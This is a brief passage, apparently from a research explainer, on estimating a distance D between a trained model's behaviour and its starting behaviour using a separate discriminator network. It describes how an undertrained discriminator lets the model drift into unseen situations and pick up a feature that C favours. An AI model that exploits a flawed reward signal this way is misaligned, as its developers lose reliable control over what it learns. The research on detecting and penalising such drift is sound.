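The distance D is also hard to estimate. The researchers trained a separate network to distinguish the new behaviour from the old, and found that when they trained this network too little, the model drifted into situations the starting model had never encountered. A developer who underestimated D would apply too small a penalty, and the model could adopt the feature C favours.
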